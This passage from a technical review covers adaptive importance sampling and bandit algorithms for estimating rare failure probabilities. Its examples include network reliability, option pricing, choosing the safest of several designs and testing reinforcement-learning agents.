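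That independence does not hold if failing runs take longer than successful ones. A time limit then cuts off more of the failures, and the estimate comes out too low. The unknown μ² is less of a problem when failures are rare. For the mixture in the four-type example, μ² is 0.2% of E[X²], so cost times X² would rank the arms almost as well.

### Tests on finance and statistics problems

Neufeld and colleagues first compared the four algorithms on pairs of estimators with the same mean and different variances. After a million turns, Thompson sampling did best when either estimator had a high variance, and UCB-V was better at medium and low variances. KL-UCB also beat UCB-V at high variances, but it never beat Thompson sampling.

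They then priced a caplet, a financial contract that pays out only if an interest rate ends above a set level called the strike. Simulations in which the rate ends lower contribute nothing to the estimate, like runs without a failure. The arms were 16 importance sampling proposals. One left the simulated rate alone, and the others pushed it upwards by different amounts. They compared bandit allocation with population Monte Carlo, which samples from a mixture of all 16 proposals and, after each batch, resets each proposal's share in proportion to the total importance weight of its samples.

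Thompson sampling clearly performed best among the bandit algorithms, and the better ones beat population Monte Carlo, especially over longer runs. But population Monte Carlo beat UCB1 throughout, and at the lowest of the three strikes it outperformed every bandit algorithm early on. Neufeld and colleagues attribute this to the fact that population Monte Carlo can use any mixture of the proposals, whereas the bandit algorithms look for the best single one. Lu and colleagues note the same limitation, saying that the bandit method searches for the best arm rather than truly adapting the proposal.

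In the third experiment, the three arms differed in their measured processor time. All used annealed importance sampling, which reaches a complicated distribution through a series of intermediate ones; more steps usually give a more precise estimate but take longer. The arms used 400, 2,000 and 8,000 steps to estimate a constant in a statistical model of diabetes. The best arm changed with the amount of training data (5, 10 or 50 cases), and Thompson sampling outperformed any fixed choice of arm.

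The most striking improvement came from weighting each observation in the final average by the inverse of its arm's measured variance. Suppose each observation from one arm has a variance of 1 and takes 1 unit of time, while each observation from another has a variance of 0.05 and takes 20 units. Time multiplied by variance is the same for both, so the algorithm favors neither arm. Running each for 200 units of time gives 200 observations from the first and ten from the second. The plain average weights all 210 equally and has a variance of 0.0045. With inverse-variance weights, the variance is 0.0025, the same as from running either arm for all 400 units.

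### Arms that estimate parts of a sum

All the arms so far estimate μ, so ideally a single arm receives every run. If the arms are the four task types instead, testing one type shows only how often the agent fails at that type, and the tester needs all four failure rates to calculate μ. An algorithm that rewarded low variance would settle on type A, where the agent never fails and the variance is therefore zero.

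*Finite-Time Analysis of Stratified Sampling for Monte Carlo* (Carpentier and Munos, 2011) studies this second problem, in which each arm is a category with a known share s and an unknown standard deviation σ. Dividing the runs in proportion to s × σ gives the lowest variance. A task type with failure rate f has a standard deviation of √(f(1−f)), or about √f for rare failures, so this is the square-root rule from the two-stage scheme. According to *Sigmoid-FTRL* (2025), the rule goes back to Jerzy Neyman in 1934, and Herbert Robbins was the first to propose approaching it sequentially, in 1952.

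Their algorithm, MC-UCB, plays each arm twice and from then on plays the arm with the largest value of

(s/T) × (σ̂ + 2β/√T),

where T is the number of plays so far, σ̂ is the measured standard deviation and β depends on the range of the outcomes and the total budget. Dividing by T keeps the allocation proportional, since an arm that has had its share drops behind the others. Carpentier and Munos tested the algorithm on pricing a financial option, with five equally likely categories and 100,000 samples. At the highest strike, its regret (here the excess squared error itself) was 9.3 × 10⁻⁴, compared with 3.6 × 10⁻² for equal allocation. An earlier algorithm by Grover, which first plays every arm √n times and then follows the measured standard deviations, reached 9.9 × 10⁻⁴. Carpentier and Munos acknowledge that such a small advantage could come from having more parameters to adjust.

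Adaptive allocation between categories brings back the bias that Neufeld and colleagues avoid, because each category's total is again divided by a number of runs that depends on the results. Carpentier, Munos and Antos (2015), in *Adaptive Strategy for Stratified Monte Carlo Sampling*, point out that this can make the errors in different categories correlated. They prove that the effect becomes negligible in large samples, and that the correlations vanish when outcomes are symmetric around their mean. The symmetry result doesn't apply to rare failures, whose outcomes are highly asymmetric, with mostly zeros and an occasional 1.

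Recent papers apply versions of this allocation to testing language models. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) uses upper confidence bounds on the variance to divide queries to a language-model judge. *Position* (2025), a paper on grounding AI evaluations in a theory of capability, proposes a simpler two-step version that asks each question a few times to measure how much performance varies, then allocates the remaining queries in proportion to the standard deviation. If a model passes a question every time in the first step, the measured standard deviation is zero and the question gets no further queries. This would happen to nearly every question if the failure occurred once in 10,000 attempts.

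### An arm without failures looks perfect

The method of Neufeld and colleagues has the same weakness. A run without a failure earns the highest possible reward, −X² = 0. Suppose the tester gives 10,000 runs each to naive Monte Carlo and the defensive mixture. The mixture produces about 74 failures, so its average reward is below zero, typically by a few millionths or less. The naive arm has a 51% chance of producing no failures, in which case its average reward is exactly 0 and it looks better than the mixture, even though it is the worse arm. If it produces one failure, its average drops to −10⁻⁴ and it looks far worse than the mixture.

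An algorithm that always played the arm with the best average so far would keep returning to the naive arm until that arm produced its first failure. This would waste about 14,000 of the 40,000 runs on average. The regret identity then gives a relative error of about 37% instead of 11%. Inverse-variance weighting would make the error worse, because an arm with no failures has a measured variance of zero and would receive all the weight, giving an estimate of zero.

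UCB1 avoids committing to the wrong arm only because its exploration bonus is far larger than the difference between the arms' average rewards. After 20,000 plays of each arm, the bonus is about 0.03 and the difference is 6.6 × 10⁻⁵. The algorithm would therefore divide the runs almost equally, which would give the 44% error already calculated.

The theoretical guarantees are correspondingly weak. In the table below, Δ is the difference in variance between the two arms, and v is the variance of the naive arm's reward. The calculations assume that X never exceeds 1.

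| Algorithm | Bound on regret | Value for a million runs |
|---|---|---|
| UCB1 | 8 ln n/Δ, plus a small constant | 1.7 × 10⁶ |
| UCB-V | 10 (v/Δ + 2) ln n | 420 |
| KL-UCB | Δ ln n/KL, plus lower-order terms | 5.4 for the main term |
| Thompson sampling with coin flips | ln n/Δ⁴ | 7 × 10¹⁷ |
| Always playing the naive arm | nΔ (exact) | 66 |

No algorithm can do worse than always playing the naive arm, so a bound above 66 is uninformative. UCB1's bound becomes informative only after tens of billions of runs, and UCB-V's after about seven million. If the tester doesn't know that type A tasks are harmless, UCB1's bound is 10,000 times larger, because the defensive mixture allows weights of up to 10 and the tester would have to rescale the rewards to allow for X² = 100.

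Only KL-UCB has a useful bound at a million runs, but its main term still allows about 82,000 plays of the naive arm. At 40,000 runs, the same formula gives 63,000 plays, which is more than the whole budget. A better algorithm would not avoid these plays, because Neufeld and colleagues prove a lower bound on regret for any algorithm that performs well across all problems of this kind, and here its main term matches that of KL-UCB's upper bound in the long run.

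Thompson sampling's bound is much too pessimistic, but the algorithm behaves oddly when failures are rare. Until a coin flip comes up 0, the probability of playing an arm is (T_k + 1)/(T₁ + T₂ + 2), so the arm that has been played more is more likely to be played next. Over the first thousand runs, when a 0 is unlikely from either arm, the naive arm's share of the runs is about equally likely to be anything between 0 and 100%.

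The mistake can last much longer if a proposal almost never samples one failure mode. In the two-stage example, a pilot that missed type B produced a mixture that sampled B only through its defensive component. This mixture gives unbiased estimates, so it is a valid arm, but it produces a B failure only about once in 1.1 million runs. Until one occurs, its measured variance is nearly eight times lower than the good mixture's, although its true variance is about 41 times higher. A bandit algorithm choosing between the two would favour the worse mixture for most realistic budgets.

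### Possible remedies

Forcing the algorithm to play every arm a minimum number of times prevents it from abandoning a good arm after a few bad results. The usual minimum of √n is far too small for rare failures. With a budget of 40,000 runs, it gives each arm at least 200, and the naive arm has only a 1.4% chance of producing a failure in that many. A 95% chance would take about 44,000 runs. *Best arm identification in rare events* (Bhattacharjee, Vijayan and Juneja, 2023) studies a similar problem in online advertising, where perhaps one viewer in a thousand clicks on an advertisement and few of those go on to buy. Treating the purchases as a Poisson process made an existing algorithm 6 to 12 times faster to compute, but it then needed 1 to 13% more samples.

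MC-UCB uses a bonus to force exploration, which wastes many runs in the four-type example. With the β that Carpentier and colleagues give for outcomes between 0 and 1, about 78% of 40,000 runs would go to type A only because it is the most common type. The variance would be nearly six times lower than with naive Monte Carlo, whereas equal shares make it 18 times lower. The tester could reduce the bonus, but only by assuming that unseen failure rates are low.

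Prior information can supply that assumption. One of the algorithms in *Exploration-free Algorithms for Multi-group Mean Estimation* (2025) requires a known positive minimum for every variance. *TS-Neyman* (2026) adapts Thompson sampling to allocation between categories, drawing each variance at random from its plausible values instead of treating the measured variance as exact. According to *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026), which deals with budgets of only 8 to 64 runs per task, *TS-Neyman* reports severe failures when rules treat measured variances as exact after a pilot with little data.

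How much a prior helps depends on what it assumes. Suppose the tester starts by treating every failure rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After 1,000 pilot runs without a failure, the expected failure rate is 1/1,002. This keeps type B in the final stage after an unlucky pilot, but type A gets the same estimate and is ten times as common, so the square-root rule would give A 89% of the runs. The variance would fall only to a third of that of naive Monte Carlo. To do better, the tester would need a specific reason to believe type A tasks are safe.

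With a graded severity score, the algorithm can learn from near misses before any failure occurs. If near misses were 100 times as common as failures, the naive arm would produce about 68 of them in 10,000 runs, enough for a reasonable comparison. The comparison is useful only if near misses and failures occur in the same places, because an arm that measures near misses efficiently may be poor at measuring failures that arise in some other way.

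A smaller model can play a similar role. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) groups exam questions by how much a small model's answers vary in meaning, then uses this variation to decide how many questions from each group to test a larger model on. On one benchmark, this reduced the squared error to about 84% of that from uniform sampling, though the benchmark measured ordinary mistakes rather than rare failures. The method also assumes negligible variance for questions that the small model always answers in the same way, which is risky if the larger model fails on one of them once in 10,000 attempts.

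Neufeld and colleagues suggest robust variance estimators for outcomes with occasional extreme values, provided the tester can put a limit on how extreme they get. These estimators are less suitable here because they reduce the influence of a few unusual observations, which in this case are the failures. One common method divides the data into groups and takes the median of the group averages. With 10,000 naive runs in ten groups, the median would be zero unless about half the groups contained a failure, and the expected total is only 0.7 failures.

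Importance sampling offers a cheaper remedy, because a failure found with one proposal also provides information about the others. If q is the proposal that produced the runs and q′ is another, the mean squared weight under q′ equals the average over runs from q of

[p(y)/q(y)] × [p(y)/q′(y)] × f(y).

When q′ is the target distribution, the second ratio is 1 and the average is μ. The tester can therefore calculate the naive arm's variance, μ(1−μ), from the mixture's estimate of μ without playing the naive arm. After 10,000 runs of the mixture, that estimate has a relative error of about 22%, which is easily small enough to detect a 31-fold difference in variance. Neufeld and colleagues mention sharing information between arms in this way as a topic for future work. Sharing would also help with the mixture that almost omits type B. The good mixture produces a B failure about once in 17,000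 runs, and the first such failure would reveal the other mixture's high variance long before that mixture produced a B failure itself.

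## Learning the mixture weights, and choosing the safest of several designs

Searching for the single best arm can miss most of the available improvement when each proposal covers different failures. Suppose again that a system has two failure modes, A and B, each with probability 5 × 10⁻⁵. One proposal raises the probability of A to 0.1 and leaves B as it is in deployment, and another does the reverse. Either proposal alone has a variance of about 5 × 10⁻⁵ per run. This improves on naive Monte Carlo by only a factor of two, because the other mode is still rare and each of its failures has a weight of 1. An equal mixture of the two proposals, weighted by the balance heuristic, has a variance of 9 × 10⁻⁸, more than 550 times lower than either proposal's.

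Finding the best mixture is easier than it might seem. If component k receives a share c_k of the runs, the mixture is q = Σ c_k q_k, and the mean squared weight of failures is

M = Σ p(y)² f(y)/q(y), summed over all possible runs.

He and Owen prove that the variance is a convex function of the shares. There are therefore no false minima, and a tester who keeps making small improvements to the shares will approach the best mixture. The useful quantity at each step is the rate at which M falls as component k's share grows:

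G_k = Σ p(y)² f(y) q_k(y)/q(y)²

This equals the average of w² f × q_k/q over runs from the mixture, where w = p/q. One set of runs therefore gives an estimate of G_k for every component, including those with few runs of their own.

In the four-type example, where each component is one type of task, G is s²f/q². With equal shares, G is 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ for B, 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ for C, 8 × 10⁻⁷ for D and zero for A, so the next run should go to B. As B's share grows, its G falls. The shares settle at exactly those given by the square-root rule, where G is 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ for B, C and D. The components don't overlap here, so a run of type B provides no information about C or D.

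### Several rare events from one set of runs

*Optimizing Mixture Importance Sampling Via Online Learning* (Liu, Xie and Lui, 2020) applies this idea to computer networks, where a provider may have promised a certain bandwidth to each of many traffic flows. Each flow has a small probability of missing its target when links fail, and its own proposal that makes the relevant failures more common. Estimating the probabilities for N flows separately, with T simulations each, takes NT simulations. But each simulated pattern of link failures shows which flows miss their targets, so simulations from a mixture of the N proposals can be used to estimate all N probabilities.

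The problem is then to choose shares that minimise some overall cost. Liu and colleagues consider two costs. One is the sum of the flows' variances. This suits flows with similar failure probabilities, but otherwise the commonest failures tend to dominate the sum, and a flow that fails once in a million runs hardly affects it. The other cost is meant for a provider who wants to know whether each flow's failure probability μₙ is above or below a limit oₙ. An estimate has to be more precise when the true value is close to the limit, so the cost is the largest value, over all flows, of

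σₙ²/(μₙ − oₙ)²,

where σₙ² is the variance per run for flow n. This is proportional to the number of runs needed to settle the hardest case.

Their algorithm for the summed variance, SumVar, starts with one run from each component. In every later round it:

1. treats all the runs so far as a sample from one mixture, whose shares are the proportions in which it has used the components;
2. estimates G_k for each component from those runs, counting a run once for every flow that failed in it;
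3. adds an allowance for uncertainty to each estimate, as UCB1 does;
4. draws one run from the component with the highest total and updates the shares.

SumVar uses every run both to learn the shares and to estimate the failure probabilities, whereas conventional optimisation methods would draw a fresh batch of runs at every step just to decide how to adjust the shares. The runs do not come from one fixed mixture, because earlier results influence which components the algorithm uses, but Liu and colleagues prove that the estimates of G_k still become accurate in the long run.

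SimCos, the algorithm for the hardest case, needs a different second step. As the shares change, a different flow can suddenly have the highest cost, so the highest cost has kinks where its rate of improvement isn't defined. SimCos instead uses a linear approximation to predict the highest cost if the next run came from each component, and chooses the component with the lowest prediction after allowing for uncertainty.

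Regret here means the amount by which the final mixture's objective value exceeds the best mixture's. Neufeld and colleagues instead define regret as the sum of the excess variances of the arms used. That would be misleading for mixtures, because a mixture can have a far lower variance than any of its components. As the number of runs T grows, SumVar's regret shrinks at least as fast as (ln T)²/T, and SimCos's at least as fast as √(ln T/T). When T is already large, quadrupling it therefore cuts the bound on SumVar's regret to a little over a quarter, but only about halves the bound for SimCos.

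Both bounds also depend on how similar the proposals are. Liu and colleagues define ξ as the largest ratio between the probabilities that any two proposals assign to the same pattern of link failures. SumVar's bound includes a factor of ξ⁵, which is 10¹⁰ when ξ is 100, so it describes long-run behaviour and is of little use for realistic numbers of runs. If two proposals never produce the same pattern, ξ is infinite and a mixture would save no runs compared with separate sampling. Liu and colleagues recommend putting the flows in separate groups in that case.

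They tested both algorithms on the Abilene backbone network, which has 12 nodes, 30 links that each fail with probability 0.01, and 132 flows. They formed groups of flows with different degrees of similarity, ran each algorithm for 80,000 rounds, and compared the results with those of an equally weighted mixture.

| Flows in the group | ξ between pairs of flows | Reduction in summed variance (SumVar) | Reduction in hardest-case cost (SimCos) |
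|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | up to 100 | 25.1% | 35.7% |
| 19 | up to 200 | 23.6% | 55.1% |
| 30 | up to 300 | 26.4% | 39.9% |
| 5 | 1,000 to 5,000 | 37.8% | 61.6% |

With the largest reduction, 61.6%, the provider needs about 38% as many runs as with equal shares. The least similar group gained most, although it improved more slowly at first. These gains are small compared with those from importance sampling itself. The experiment compared continuous learning only with equal shares, so it doesn't show whether continuous learning beats a pilot followed by fixed shares.

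The algorithms also start from proposals that already produce each flow's failures efficiently. This matters because Liu and colleagues calculate the allowance for uncertainty from observed results, so a failure mode that has not yet appeared does not increase it.

### Exploring a divided space

Daisee, the algorithm of Lu and colleagues, keeps an allowance for regions where nothing has happened yet. The tester divides the space of possible runs into K regions that don't overlap and chooses a fixed proposal for each. For rare failures, the quantity to learn is each region's contribution to μ, which is s × f in the four-type example. After one run in every region, Daisee repeats the following steps:

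1. It estimates each region's contribution by averaging the weighted results from that region.
2. It adds an exploration bonus of cτ√(ln t/N), where t is the number of runs so far, N is the number in that region, τ measures how widely the region's results can vary and c is a constant of about 3.2.
3. It chooses a region at random, with probability proportional to the total, and draws a run there.

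UCB1 always plays the arm with the highest total, whereas Daisee turns the totals into sampling shares, since the aim is to learn a whole distribution. Its regret on each turn is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the regions' true shares of μ, written π, to the sampling shares q:

Σ π ln(π/q), summed over the regions.

Lu and colleagues chose this measure because Chatterjee and Diaconis had shown that the number of samples importance sampling needs grows exponentially with the divergence between the target and the proposal. Lu and colleagues prove that Daisee's total regret over T runs grows no faster than √T (ln T)^¾, so the average regret per run tends to zero. The proof assumes that results within a region are sub-Gaussian, meaning that extreme values are no more likely than under a normal distribution of known width. Importance weights often violate this assumption, but they satisfy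 it whenever they have a known upper limit.

Sampling in proportion to π has a drawback for estimating μ, because it uses the same shares as the cross-entropy fit, which did worse than equal shares in the four-type example. However, Lu and colleagues extend their bound to other measures of regret, including one based on the variance of the weights.

The bonus is a bigger problem for very rare failures, as it was with MC-UCB. In the four-type example, each result is either zero or s, so the standard choice of τ is s/2. After 40,000 runs, type A's bonus would still be nearly 400 times μ, and about 79% of the runs would go to type A.

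The published tests used much more frequent events. In one, Lu and colleagues divided the interval from 0 to 1 into 100 regions, where one draw in a hundred gave a non-zero result. They compared several forms of bonus, tuning a constant for each, and the form used in their theory had the lowest regret over ten repetitions. In further tests, total regret rose roughly in proportion to √T, as predicted. It was higher with more regions, more variable results and a greater contrast between the largest and smallest contributions, a contrast that rare failures tend to produce.

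Daisee keeps the regions it starts with, so a poor division limits how good the proposal can become. An extension, HiDaisee, splits a region in two once it has at least ten samples and their effective sample size is too small relative to their number. In a one-dimensional test, HiDaisee started more slowly than Daisee because it began with a single region, but it ended with the lowest divergence. Lu and colleagues leave the theory of HiDaisee to future work.

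### Moving the components instead of changing their shares

The algorithms so far adjust how often to use each component, but the components themselves stay fixed, or at most split. Helal and Elvira (2025), in *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability*, do the opposite. Their method, subset adaptive importance sampling (SAIS), gives every component an equal share and moves the components towards the failures, without a bandit algorithm. The inputs are continuous and follow a known distribution, and a performance function S scores each run, with failure at zero or below. Each component is a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution with its own centre and spread. In each round, the method:

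1. draws the same number of runs from every component;
2. selects the tenth of each component's eligible runs that came closest to failure, pools them and uses them to set a temporary failure threshold;
3. assigns each run to the component most likely to have produced it;
4. refits each component to its assigned runs by the cross-entropy method, using balance-heuristic weights;
5. estimates μ from the round's real failures.

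The rounds continue until the temporary threshold reaches zero. The final estimate is an average of the estimates from all rounds, with later rounds weighted more heavily. The cross-entropy method can go wrong by drifting towards a single failure mode. The second and third steps guard against this, because every component contributes to the threshold and each is refitted to the runs near it. When the effective sample size is low, the algorithm also evens out the weights before refitting, so that a few heavily weighted runs don't determine the new shape.

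Helal and Elvira compared SAIS with SS-IS, which moves a single proposal through successive thresholds, and with CE-PMC, which refits a mixture by cross-entropy. The table gives relative errors over 100 repetitions, with 200 runs per component in each round. SAIS and CE-PMC had six components on the first two problems and 30 on the last. The final column shows the error that naive Monte Carlo would have with as many runs as SAIS, assuming SAIS took 12, 10 and 5 rounds on the three problems.

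| Failure regions | μ | SS-IS | CE-PMC | SAIS | Naive Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 3.5 × 10⁻³ | 73% | 37% | 2.9% | 14% |
| Four | 6.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 21% | 180% | 3.3% | 114% |
| Many, scattered | 7.3 × 10⁻² | 992% | 3.9% | 3.4% | 2.0% |

SS-IS has only one component, so it used far fewer runs per round. When SAIS also used 200 runs per round, as four components of 50, its errors were 15% and 16% on the first two problems, still lower than SS-IS's. On the last problem, failures are common enough that naive Monte Carlo would beat all three methods, and CE-PMC was more accurate than SAIS when each component had only 50 runs. SAIS's advantage over naive Monte Carlo is clearest at a failure probability of 6.4 × 10⁻⁵, where naive Monte Carlo would need about 14 million runs to match the accuracy SAIS achieved with roughly 12,000.

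That result depends on having enough components. With two components for the four failure regions, SAIS had an error of 34%, even with 200 runs each. A tester who doesn't know how many failure modes exist can't be sure of choosing enough components, although extra ones did no harm on this problem.

Helal and Elvira also tested a simple failure boundary in up to 100 dimensions, with a true probability of 2.33 × 10⁻⁴. At 80 dimensions, the estimates were 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ from SAIS, 4.8 × 10⁻⁴ from CE-PMC, and 5.6 × 10⁻¹² from SS-IS, which is too low by a factor of about 40 million. All these tests used mathematical formulas with a graded score. SAIS needs such a score, as does the ordinary cross-entropy method.

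### Which design fails least often?

A tester comparing several versions of a system may only need to know which one has the lowest μ. *Selecting the Safest Design in Rare Event Settings* (Bhattacharjee and Juneja, 2024) treats this as best-arm identification. Each design is an arm, and the algorithm must identify the safest with an error probability of at most δ, using as few runs as possible.

In their example, three designs have failure probabilities of 10⁻⁴, 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻¹⁰. The tester first runs all three equally often. After tens of thousands of runs each, the first design has failed several times and the others have not, so the tester drops it. After millions more, the second design has failed several times and the third still has not. The tester can then choose the third design without ever seeing it fail. Estimating its failure probability to within 10% would take 10¹² runs.

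A short calculation shows why so few failures are enough. If the last two designs were equally safe and had equal numbers of runs, each failure would be equally likely to come from either. The chance that five failures all came from the second design would be 1 in 32, or about 3%, and five failures take about five million runs of that design. If the second design instead receives a share v of the runs, the chance that k failures all come from it is vᵏ. In n runs there are about nvμ₂ failures, where μ₂ is its failure probability, so the strength of the evidence is

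nμ₂ × v ln(1/v).

This is largest when v = 1/e, or about 37%, so the apparently safer design should get the other 63% of the runs. This agrees with the optimal allocation that Bhattacharjee and Juneja derive for designs whose safety differs greatly. If one design takes longer to simulate, it should get fewer runs.

The number of runs needed is proportional to 1/μ₂, where μ₂ is the failure probability of the second-safest design. The comparison therefore needs ten times as many runs if every failure probability falls tenfold, but hardly any more if only the safest design improves. For the three designs above and δ = 0.05, the theoretical minimum is about 5.8 million runs on average. A practical algorithm needs more because it checks the results repeatedly, and each check adds a chance of choosing the wrong design. With the stopping threshold that Bhattacharjee and Juneja use, and equal numbers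 of runs, the last two designs would need about 32 million each.

This saving disappears when the two safest designs have similar failure probabilities. If these were 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁶, the theoretical minimum would be about 1.8 billion runs. Estimating both to within 10% would take only about 190 million runs, but those estimates would not be precise enough to rank the designs.

The standard algorithm, Track and Stop, repeatedly calculates the best allocation from the observed failure rates and directs new runs to match it. This works badly before any failures have occurred. Even after failures appear, the theoretical allocation can give an unsafe design so few runs that it is expected to fail less than once. Bhattacharjee and Juneja therefore increase the batch size tenfold each time until failures appear, and eliminate a design as soon as the evidence against it is strong enough. Once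 a design has failed more than 20 times, they also pause it until the final stage.

In simulations of systems with four components, the algorithm always chose the safest design. However, each test was repeated only 1/δ times, so by the rule of three, the absence of errors shows only that the error rate is below about 3δ. The running times fit the theory. In two tests, the second-safest design had a failure probability on the order of 10⁻⁶. The algorithm took 1.3 seconds on average when the safest design was about 100 times safer than the second-safest, and 53.2 seconds when the two were similarly safe.

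A clean record is enough to choose a design only if all failures count equally. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' advertising problem, rarer payments can be larger. An arm that has paid nothing so far could still have the highest average, so the number of samples grows with the rarity of the rarest arm's payments. The same would be true if a tester ranked designs by average damage, because one rare but very damaging failure could make the design with the cleanest record the worst choice.

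## Simulated robots, cars and aircraft

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error, so training leaves a long record of failures from before the agent became reliable. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) used that record to build a proposal distribution. After nearly 300,000 training runs, one of their agents, which kept a simulated human body standing, fell about once in 110,000 runs. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall, they would have needed about 330,000 ordinary test runs, more than the agent's training took. They ruled out the cross-entropy method because their test recorded only whether a run failed, and the finished agent failed too rarely to provide enough examples for fitting a proposal.

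### Learning from weaker versions of an agent

The tester chooses the starting conditions x, such as a pose or the shape of a race track, but cannot control the chance events that follow. Let f(x) be the probability that a run starting from x fails. Starting conditions correspond to the task types in the four-type example, so the square-root rule applies, and the best proposal samples x in proportion to p(x)√f(x).

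Since f(x) is unknown, Uesato and colleagues train a neural network to predict it from the training record. For each training run, the network receives the starting conditions, how far training had progressed and how much random noise the agent was adding to its actions. It learns to predict whether the run failed. To estimate μ for the finished agent, the tester then:

1. draws x from the target distribution;
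2. accepts x with probability √f(x), and otherwise returns to step 1;
3. runs the agent from the accepted x, recording 1/√f(x) if the run fails and zero if it doesn't;
4. averages the recorded values and multiplies by Z, the mean of √f(x) over a large number of fresh draws from the target distribution.

Only step 3 requires running the agent, which takes far more compute than evaluating the network. An accepted x has probability p(x)√f(x)/Z under the proposal, so its importance weight is Z/√f(x). The estimate is therefore unbiased even if the network's predictions are poor, as long as they are above zero wherever failures can happen.

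Multiplying every prediction by the same constant changes nothing, because it cancels between Z and √f(x), so the network only has to learn the relative risk of each start. If an early version of the agent fails a thousand times as often as the finished one, but from the same starts, it provides a thousand times as many failures to learn from.

For example, suppose 1% of starts are hard, with a predicted failure rate of 0.04, and the rest are easy, with a predicted rate of 10⁻⁶. The tester accepts 20% of the hard starts and 0.1% of the easy ones, so about two-thirds of the runs begin from hard starts. A failure from a hard start has a weight of 0.015, and one from an easy start has a weight of 3. The tester draws about 334 starts for every run, but rejecting a start takes little computation.

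Uesato and colleagues tested the method on two tasks. In one, an agent steers a simulated car round a track and fails if it hits a wall. In the other, the agent must keep a simulated human body standing and fails if the head drops below 0.7 metres. To search for a failure, they drew 1,000 tracks or 10,000 starting poses, ran the agent on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed. The search figures below are medians over five agents.

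| | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Runs to find a failure, naive | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Runs to find a failure, with predictor | 5 | 33 |
| Speed-up | 198-fold | 3,100-fold |
| Runs to estimate μ within a factor of three, naive | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| Runs to estimate μ within a factor of three, with predictor | 750 | 15,000 |
| Speed-up | 14-fold | 34-fold |

Finding a humanoid failure took 6 minutes of computing time instead of 77 hours. Training the predictor took another 70 minutes, so the overall speed-up was 61-fold.

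The gain is smaller for estimation, which has to cover all failures. The accuracy target was also loose, since estimates only had to fall within a factor of three of the true value 95% of the time. Naive Monte Carlo needs only about five expected failures to meet that target, compared with 100 for a 10% error. An estimate that omitted half of the failures would still pass. However, Uesato and colleagues also found a clear advantage with stricter targets.

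They then used the estimates to choose the most reliable of 50 versions of the humanoid agent, saved at regular intervals during training. With naive Monte Carlo, 36 of the 50 never failed, so the tester could not rank those 36. The version chosen with the predictor was more than three times as reliable as the one chosen with naive Monte Carlo. Reliability rose and fell during training, so taking the last version would have been a poor strategy.

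### Do weaker agents fail in the same places?

The method assumes that earlier versions of an agent fail in ways related to how the final version fails. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the method is insufficient when this isn't true. One check is to run the finished agent again from the starts that caused failures in training. On the humanoid task, this typically found a failure in about 10,000 runs, far sooner than random testing. But one of the five agents survived all of those starts and still failed from others.

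*DreamTest* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the overlap directly for an agent that parks a car. The finished agent was run from 4,547 starts in the training record. Seventy-one failures became passes and 20 passes became failures, so the failure rate fell from 2.6% to 1.4%. By these figures, the finished agent still failed from about 40% of the starts where an earlier version had failed, but from fewer than 0.5% of the others. Past failures are therefore very useful for finding failures in the finished agent. They are less reliable for estimating its failure rate, because about three in ten of its failures came from starts where an earlier version had succeeded. A good predictor might still rate some of those starts as risky if they resemble recorded failures.

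In the example with hard and easy starts, suppose the predictor misses a new failure mode, and the finished agent fails from easy starts at a rate of 10⁻⁴ instead of the predicted 10⁻⁶. The true μ is then 5.0 × 10⁻⁴, and easy starts account for a fifth of it. In 10,000 runs, the tester would begin about 3,300 from easy starts and expect 0.33 failures from them, so 72% of repetitions would contain none. In those repetitions, as with a pilot that misses a failure mode, the estimate would be too low, at about 4.0 × 10⁻⁴, with a calculated error of only 6%.

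Uesato and colleagues' method provides some protection against this. A predictor trained on weaker agents usually overestimates the risk, which keeps the weights down. For the humanoid, they also used a predictor that compares each start with the 32 most similar ones in the record and gives a higher failure probability when none is close.

They also suggest running naive Monte Carlo alongside the method and using its result if it finds several failures. This at most doubles the computation, but it biases the estimate upwards, because the tester uses the naive count only when it is high. If the naive runs produce one failure on average and the tester switches to their result at three or more, the combined estimate is 18% too high on average.

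Later work in this line has concentrated on finding failures. Biagiola and Tonella (2023), in *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, also train a predictor on the training record. Instead of picking the riskiest starting condition from a random batch, they repeatedly alter one to raise its predicted risk. On parking, humanoid and driving tasks, they found 50% more failures than the search method of Uesato and colleagues, and these were 78% more diverse on average. Xu and colleagues train a model that simulates the whole run, including the agent's actions, and then predicts whether it fails. Combined with a search algorithm, the model found between 22% and 79% more new failures than the strongest alternative, depending on the task. Neither method estimates how common the failures are, which would require knowing how likely the search was to select each starting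 condition.

### Failures that build up over many steps

Choosing the start helps only if some starts are much riskier than others. If an aircraft crashes because of a series of sensor errors, every start may have about the same failure rate. The square-root rule then gives a proposal that hardly differs from the target distribution. In that case, the tester has to change the probabilities of the random disturbances at each step, such as sensor errors or gusts of wind.

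Let d(a | s) be the probability of disturbance a when the system is in state s, and let V(s) be the probability of eventual failure from that state. If a moves the system to state s′ and nothing else is random, then Corso and colleagues give the ideal proposal as

q(a | s) = d(a | s) × V(s′)/V(s).

The proposal multiplies the probability of each disturbance by the factor by which that disturbance changes the chance of failure. The weight of a run is the product of d/q = V(s)/V(s′) over all its steps. Every V cancels except the first and the last, and the last is 1 if the run fails. If every run starts from the same state, every weight equals the initial V, which is μ, so this is the zero-variance proposal described earlier, written one step at a time.

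In practice V is unknown, but the formula shows why a proposal should depend on the state. Suppose that at each of five steps a device is pushed left with probability 0.1, right with probability 0.1 and otherwise not at all. It falls if all five pushes go the same way, so μ = 2 × 10⁻⁵. The best proposal that ignores the state pushes left or right with equal probability at every step. One run in 16 then fails, and reaching a 10% error takes 1,500 runs. Each additional step would roughly double that number. A proposal that depends on the state can draw the first direction at random and then repeat it, so that every run fails with a weight of exactly μ.

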